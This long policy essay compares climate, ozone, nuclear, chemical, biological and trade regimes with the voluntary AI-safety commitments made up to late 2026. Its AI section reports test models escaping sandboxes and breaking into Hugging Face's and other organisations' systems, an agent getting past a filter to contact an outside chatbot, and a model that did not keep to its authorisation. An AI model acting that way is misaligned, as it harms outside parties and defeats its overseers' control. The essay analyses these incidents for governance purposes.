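The Paris Agreement relies on pledges, but adds regular reports and asks members for a more ambitious target every five years. Nearly every country has joined. The United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026, without any penalty under the agreement. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than the year before. By the end of September 2025, only 60 members had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

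The same report estimates that current policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, and that 2.3 to 2.5 degrees is likely if governments keep all their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections were between 3 and 3.5 degrees. The newer projections are an improvement, but they are still above the agreement's goal of staying well below 2 degrees. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement, because solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same years.

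### Nordhaus's climate club

Countries can't easily punish a polluter by polluting more, because that harms everyone, including the countries that kept their promises. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* gives this as the reason climate treaties can sustain so little cooperation. A club, by contrast, can penalize only the country that broke the rules.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a club in 2015. Members would all set a carbon price of at least, for example, $25 a tonne, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff corresponds to the penalty above 7. In Nordhaus's simulations, a club without tariffs fell apart, while one with low tariffs attracted most of the world when the carbon price was modest. At $100 a tonne, it was hard to hold a large club together even with much higher tariffs. A club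 therefore lets members promise more before others stay away, but there is still a trade-off between depth and participation.

A uniform tariff is deliberately crude. The alternative is to tax each import according to the emissions from making it, but Barrett points out that two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending on where each factory got its electricity. Such a tax would also stop outsiders from undercutting members' industries, but they would still gain from letting others pay for a stable climate.

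Governments have been cautious about penalizing countries that don't join climate agreements. The G7 countries started a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it has no tariff against outsiders. The European Union began charging for the emissions behind imported steel, cement and a few other products in 2026, but this protects its own producers more than it punishes countries for staying outside a treaty.

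Barrett prefers to divide the climate problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best. States did roughly this in 2016, when they added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement could likewise have strict rules for the few things that members can control at the border and looser rules for the rest, but the strict rules might then not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

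### What AI shares with the ozone case

A few countries used most of the world's CFCs when the Montreal talks began, so a small group could start an agreement that covered most of the problem, as with frontier AI. Both technologies also depend on goods that customs officers can stop, although AI chips are harder to find than tanks of CFCs because they are small for their value. Products designed with AI are much harder to control at the border. Montreal's members had the same difficulty with goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. They considered banning these goods and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

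Poorer countries might also join an AI agreement for reasons similar to those that led them to join the ozone treaty. They wanted refrigerators and didn't much care which chemical was inside, so the ozone fund satisfied them. Many governments want AI for hospitals, schools and offices, and access to models that members have already tested might satisfy them in much the same way. It would not satisfy a government that wants AI for its armed forces or doesn't trust the supplier.

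The biggest difference is that frontier AI has no substitute, as CFCs did. A company that gave up CFCs could sell a replacement to the same customers, while a company that stops training more capable models gives up the product itself. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. Members of an AI agreement would need to impose much larger penalties to outweigh what other countries would give up by joining, and the countries with the most to give up are best able to resist.

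The Montreal Protocol could also work even if some countries phased out CFCs late. A developing country that kept using them for ten more years did limited damage, which other members could roughly estimate. Some AI risks, such as fraud, are similar, because each country that adopts good rules reduces the harm somewhat. But if the danger is a single model that nobody can control, a ten-year grace period for one country capable of building it could make the whole agreement fail.

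## Whether weak institutions grow stronger: nuclear, chemical, biological and trade agreements

The ozone convention of 1985 contained almost no obligations, yet five years later governments had agreed to end the use of CFCs. Belfield hopes AI institutions will develop in a similar way. He describes the path to his four institutions as "incremental, iterative and moderate", and expects the first structures to create pressure to close loopholes. If he is right, governments could found a modest body that the leading powers will accept now, and strengthen it later.

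His main model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, grew this way, but it took forty years. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors after half a century, and the World Trade Organization has lost one of its most important powers.

### How the nuclear inspectors got their powers

In December 1953, after the Baruch Plan had failed, President Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal for an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully and check that they didn't use its help to build weapons.

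| Date | New power | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Inspect projects that the agency supplies or that governments submit to it | The arms race, and the spread of civilian reactors |
| 1970–71 | Keep account of all nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme | French and Chinese bomb tests, and fear that many more countries would follow |
| 1992–95 | Ask to visit undeclared sites, use other governments' intelligence, take environmental samples | The discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
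| 1997 | Demand much wider declarations, and visit more places at short notice | Iraq again, and North Korea |

The 1957 Statute gave inspectors access to any place and any record, but only in projects that came under the agency. Most governments bought their reactors directly from the United States or another supplier, so for years the inspectors had little to inspect. One of their first jobs, in 1959, concerned three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a research reactor in Japan.

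The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, changed this. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and had to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. A 1971 model agreement, which set out the details, greatly widened what the agency covered but narrowed inspectors' access. On routine visits, they could enter only agreed points in plants that the government had declared. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had wanted such limits to protect their commercial secrets.

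Iraq exploited this gap. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the declared material was in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The agency found this out only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the programme might have stayed secret until it produced a bomb.

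In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. Countries that adopt it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. But each country decides whether to adopt the protocol. More than 140 had done so by 2025, though Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not.

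### What happens when inspectors find a breach

The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. Thirteen of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions, which takes nine votes and no veto. So the agency's powers to investigate grew a lot between 1957 and 1997, but the means of punishing violations hardly changed.

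The improved inspections worked quickly in North Korea. The country admitted inspectors in 1992, and within months their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the Board demanded access to two suspected waste sites that American satellite photographs had revealed. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions because China opposed them.

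The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, although the Board had first reported the problem thirteen years earlier, early enough for the Council to act.

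*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says that North Korea is the only country that has left the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true but a little generous to the treaty, because North Korea made some of its plutonium while still a member.

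### Iran up to November 2026

An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and Russia and China let several rounds of sanctions pass. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the limits, as the agency's reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified.

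The Board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board put off reporting the breach to the Security Council three times. It did so on 9 September 2026, more than six months into a second war. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

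The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, which the procedure could not force them to apply.

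Iran and Western countries disagree about why inspectors can't return. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the UN in Vienna as saying that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports the Western reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. It also reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's excuse is more plausible during attacks than it was during the long lull between the wars.

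Before the strikes of June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are at one site, but it can't verify this. On 13 November 2026 it reported that it could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left the rest of the world knowing much less about the uranium.

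Iran might still leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 23 November a senior member of parliament said that parliament could pass the necessary law very quickly if the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

The treaty's members have been unable to agree on a response. Their review conference in May 2026 ended without a final document, which needs every member's consent, as had those of 2015 and 2022. A late draft no longer mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or any concern about North Korea's weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), but members still didn't agree. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran, while *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*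 (2026) mentions differences over disarmament. The treaty still binds its members. But as long as one member can block a decision, these conferences are unlikely to give the inspectors new powers, such as by requiring every member to adopt an Additional Protocol.

### Whether the treaty reduced proliferation

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people predicted in the 1960s, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not be the reason. Countries that never wanted a bomb had little to lose by joining. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of thirteen earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

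In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from countries' reasons for joining it. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. For high-risk countries, the estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If those rates held for twenty years, about 75 per cent of high-risk non-members and about 20 per cent of high-risk members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point.

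This is a large effect, and CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far. It can't fully solve the problem, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to look like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The study also doesn't show which part of the treaty mattered. Members make a public promise, accept inspections and risk sanctions if caught breaking the rules, and any of these may have restrained them. The result is therefore stronger evidence for having the treaty than for any one way of strengthening it.

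### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with a complete ban but no means of checking compliance. Members may complain to the Security Council about a suspected violation, but a permanent member can veto the investigation.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the truth, but no international body had the right to inspect the site. Firm evidence came from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

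This was at least as big a shock as Iraq, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its biotechnology companies' trade secrets. It also doubted that inspections could catch a determined cheat, since a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria and clean up afterwards. The convention took effect more than fifty years ago and still relies on voluntary reports and a support office with a handful of staff.

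### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since it took effect in 1997. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The convention allowed no deadline later than 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and nobody punished either country. This fits the managerial school's view that many states comply slowly because the work is difficult. But both countries also wanted to get rid of these weapons, which were old and dangerous to store, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985.

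Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. This power is formally much stronger than any the nuclear agency has, but no country has ever used it. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. The power may still deter some cheating, but this is hard to judge because it has never been used.

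Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Within six weeks of the attack, the OPCW had approved a plan for destroying Syria's weapons. By the following summer, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. But the Syrian government had not declared everything. It used sarin again in 2017, and Russia then vetoed renewing the mandate of the joint UN–OPCW team that was identifying those responsible.

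In June 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Russia voted against this but couldn't block it, because the convention requires only a two-thirds majority. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made Syria's government give up its remaining weapons, and inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

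### A trade court that lost its power

The international trade system gained stronger enforcement powers nearly half a century after it began. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because every country had to accept it, including the loser. When governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they reversed this rule, making a ruling binding unless every member rejected it, including the winner. A seven-member Appellate Body would hear appeals, and if the loser still didn't comply, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs against it.

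But appointing new members to the Appellate Body still required everyone's consent. The United States complained that the body was inventing obligations that governments had never accepted, particularly in cases about American duties on cheap imports. It blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. In December 2019 two members' terms ended, leaving only one of the three needed to hear a case. A country that loses a dispute can now suspend the ruling by appealing, because the body has no members left to hear the appeal. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and several dozen other members have agreed on a substitute procedure, but the United States has not joined.

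This happened without any government amending the treaty or leaving the organisation. Even if the founders of an AI body give it binding powers, one member could stop it from using them if that member can block its budget or the appointment of its officials.

### What growth depended on

A shock helped strengthen an institution only if the most powerful states wanted it to have new powers and would accept the effects on themselves. Within a few years, the United States supported stronger nuclear inspections but rejected biological ones. A large part of the reason was who would bear the burden. The five recognised nuclear powers had little to fear from the Additional Protocol, because they were allowed to have nuclear weapons and could choose what to open to inspectors, whereas biological inspectors would have visited American companies.

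AI looks more like the biological case in this respect, since most of the companies inspectors would need to visit are in the two leading countries. The chemical convention shows that great powers will sometimes accept inspectors on their own territory, but it banned weapons they no longer wanted.

Voting rules also affected whether institutions gained or lost powers. The chemical convention's members could add a power by a two-thirds vote. The biological convention's members seek consensus, and the trade organisation's consensus rule let one member undo a power that all had agreed to. If founders want a weak institution to grow stronger, the rule for changing its powers may be more important than the powers it starts with. But a leading state that sees this will be more reluctant to join, for the same reason that it would refuse to join an institution that was strong from the start.

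Even the institutions that grew stronger did so slowly. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, and many countries took years more to ratify it. AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By the spring of 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can reliably measure. That is more than 270 times as long, after about three years. The tasks are mostly software work, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became, but rules based on what models could do in 2023 would have missed most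 of what they can do now.

The best argument for founding a modest body anyway comes from Syria. The OPCW could act within weeks because it already had inspectors, laboratories and agreed procedures when the United States and Russia suddenly wanted to use them. In 1991 the nuclear agency likewise had people ready to send to Iraq within weeks of the Security Council's order. An AI body with few powers could train inspectors and test its methods, and have them ready if governments changed their minds after an accident. This would be useful only if the accident left time to respond, as there was in Iraq, which had not yet built a bomb when inspectors found its programme.

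## What voluntary commitments on AI have achieved

By late 2026, no worldwide body had the right to inspect an AI company. Governments had relied on promises, first from companies and later from one another, and enough time has passed to judge some of them.

The fairest test of a voluntary commitment is whether it changed anyone's conduct when keeping it meant giving something up. Companies, like the states Downs and colleagues studied, can comply at a high rate by promising what they would have done anyway.

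### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded fifteen AI companies to accept eight commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, labelling AI-made images and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

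Companies scored highest on the commitments that required the least of them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. They averaged 92 per cent on labelling audio and images, but half of them made no such models and so had nothing to label. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that figure doesn't match its company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government.

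Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements quiet, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promise. High scores don't prove that the promises worked. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed next averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business simply fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no system for monitoring the companies, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the commitments.

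### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each agreed to publish a framework that set out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

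Publishing a document is the easiest part of this promise, but many signatories didn't do it. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short in some way. In November 2025, eight of the twenty still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the French company Mistral among those without one.

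The other twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent. The criteria are harsh for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

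The wording matters more when judging costly promises. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies said only that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". These companies also described intolerable risk in words like "severe", without saying how to measure it. A company can keep a promise like this by deciding that no risk is severe enough, much as League members after 1921 could decide that no aggression had occurred. Several companies also judged their own risks relative to their competitors', so lower standards at one company could excuse lower standards at another.

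Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of the significant changes. They missed 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

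These figures are probably somewhat too harsh. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it was also strengthened in other ways, and by a looser standard only 30 per cent of the changes went unannounced. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. But the direction of the changes is clear enough.

Hardly anyone has checked whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effect uncertain, partly because there is little public information and no standard outside audit.

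### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic made the much more expensive promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has affected how the company releases models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security and added filters to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which the policy required these measures. This is probably the best example of a company spending money to keep a safety promise, although Anthropic could still sell the model.

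In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that Anthropic revised its policy without consulting safety researchers, governments or the people affected.

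Anthropic openly replaced its promise, and Zhu notes that it is the only company that publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version. But the new pledge applies mostly when the company has a comfortable lead, which makes it easy to keep because the company would lose fairly little by pausing.

The change is understandable from Anthropic's point of view. As in the missile table, a side that stops alone ends up worse off, and a pause by one company does little for safety if the others carry on. These are also good reasons not to rely on any single company's promise to stop.

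### The pauses after the summer's incidents

Companies did stop some work later in 2026, after failures during testing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

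OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September OpenAI paused again after an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, that model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

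The pauses came after outsiders had been harmed, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the companies' frameworks. A pause caused by a framework would be expected to start when a test crossed a threshold, before anyone outside the company was harmed. OpenAI had good reasons to pause even without a promise, since its models had attacked another company and it needed to find out how.

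The frameworks may still have influenced how the companies responded. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that lacked stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is the closest example of a threshold set in advance restricting a company at its own expense. But it happened less than a month after the break-in, so nobody can say what OpenAI would have done about the threshold if the break-in had not occurred.

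The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks and survive. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and no rival had to pause too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a model through an external interface, so they learn little about how the company uses its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which evaluators work in the company's offices with roughly an employee's access.

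In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence for voluntary cooperation, because Anthropic let an outsider look for embarrassing faults before that summer's incidents put it under pressure.

The second such assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

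In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

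Companies may find it hard to keep their promise to admit evaluators, who may see trade secrets or discover something that leads to a lawsuit. Much depends on the terms of access. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have continuous access and to publish a detailed report at least every three months, from which companies could remove only sensitive information. The pledges will have worked if a company lets its evaluators publish a finding it would rather have kept quiet.

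### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

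The auditor could be useful if the companies pick one willing to criticise them. It is too early to know, because the accord was only about two months old at the end of November. The accord also came soon after the summer's incidents, which might have led some of the companies to hire auditors anyway.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Call

Governments made two joint declarations on frontier AI that autumn. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) list the signatories given below.

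| | Finnish–Norwegian call, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
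| **Companies** | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| **Notable absentees** | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Germany, India, Google, Meta, xAI |
| **New institution** | Explore creating one | Explore whether some mechanism for reporting incidents would help |

Accounts differ on how many countries backed the September call. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), by the president of the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, refers to 22. The Finnish president's page lists 22 people, but two are Finnish and one heads the European Commission, so the list covers 20 states.

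The Canadian prime minister's office listed six governments and ten companies as signatories of the Paris Call, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The Dutch page, published later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian office had said it would keep updating its list, so nine governments have probably signed. It is unclear whether Sakana did.

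In the September call, leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not propose giving it the power to stop anyone.

The Paris Call, issued seven weeks later, mentions the September call among the efforts it builds on, but not that call's proposal for an institution. Only five of the twenty governments behind the September call signed the Paris Call.

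The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation, but only "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives some independent testers access may therefore not have to do anything new. The companies also promised to build in ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use, and to publish test results in a common format. These promises could require more of them. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

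The signatories of the Paris Call set no level of risk at which a company must stop. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, had no objection to the text but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). He is right that most earlier pledges had nobody to follow them up. By late 2025, Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it did not have to explain why when it signed in Paris.

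The follow-up so far is mostly plans. Britain wants to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states may choose different ways to supervise models.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, joined the Paris discussions, but the US government didn't sign the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to every voluntary promise. Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, and less than two weeks later, on 22 November, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay about the danger of humans losing control of superintelligence.

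### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Neither can give orders. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. Participation was much wider than in earlier AI initiatives.

The panel presented a preliminary report at the Geneva meeting. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres announced four initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a Global Fund for AI. None of these limits what the leading companies build.

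Tony Oweke helped create both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission. He told Stokel-Walker that governments can't review them, and perhaps give them more power, until 2027 or 2028. He also complained that AI companies had called on governments to act together but had not taken part meaningfully in the UN's discussions of AI.

On 21 September the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council in New York. According to Aguirre, the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre wanted governments to go much further, with compulsory licences, criminal liability for executives and a ban on developing AI that can improve itself.

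The day before the Security Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States can veto the Council's decisions, so the Council could listen to the companies but had little prospect of regulating them.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He said the organisation would help countries share AI and coordinate their rules, but he did not propose inspections or penalties. Sharing AI might attract developing countries, as aid attracts them to environmental treaties, but it doesn't require China to restrain its own developers.

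### The United States and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced that the two leading AI powers had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

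The two leaders met again in November, around the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. The 2026 agreement seems broader, but Bessent's is the only public account of what the leaders said.

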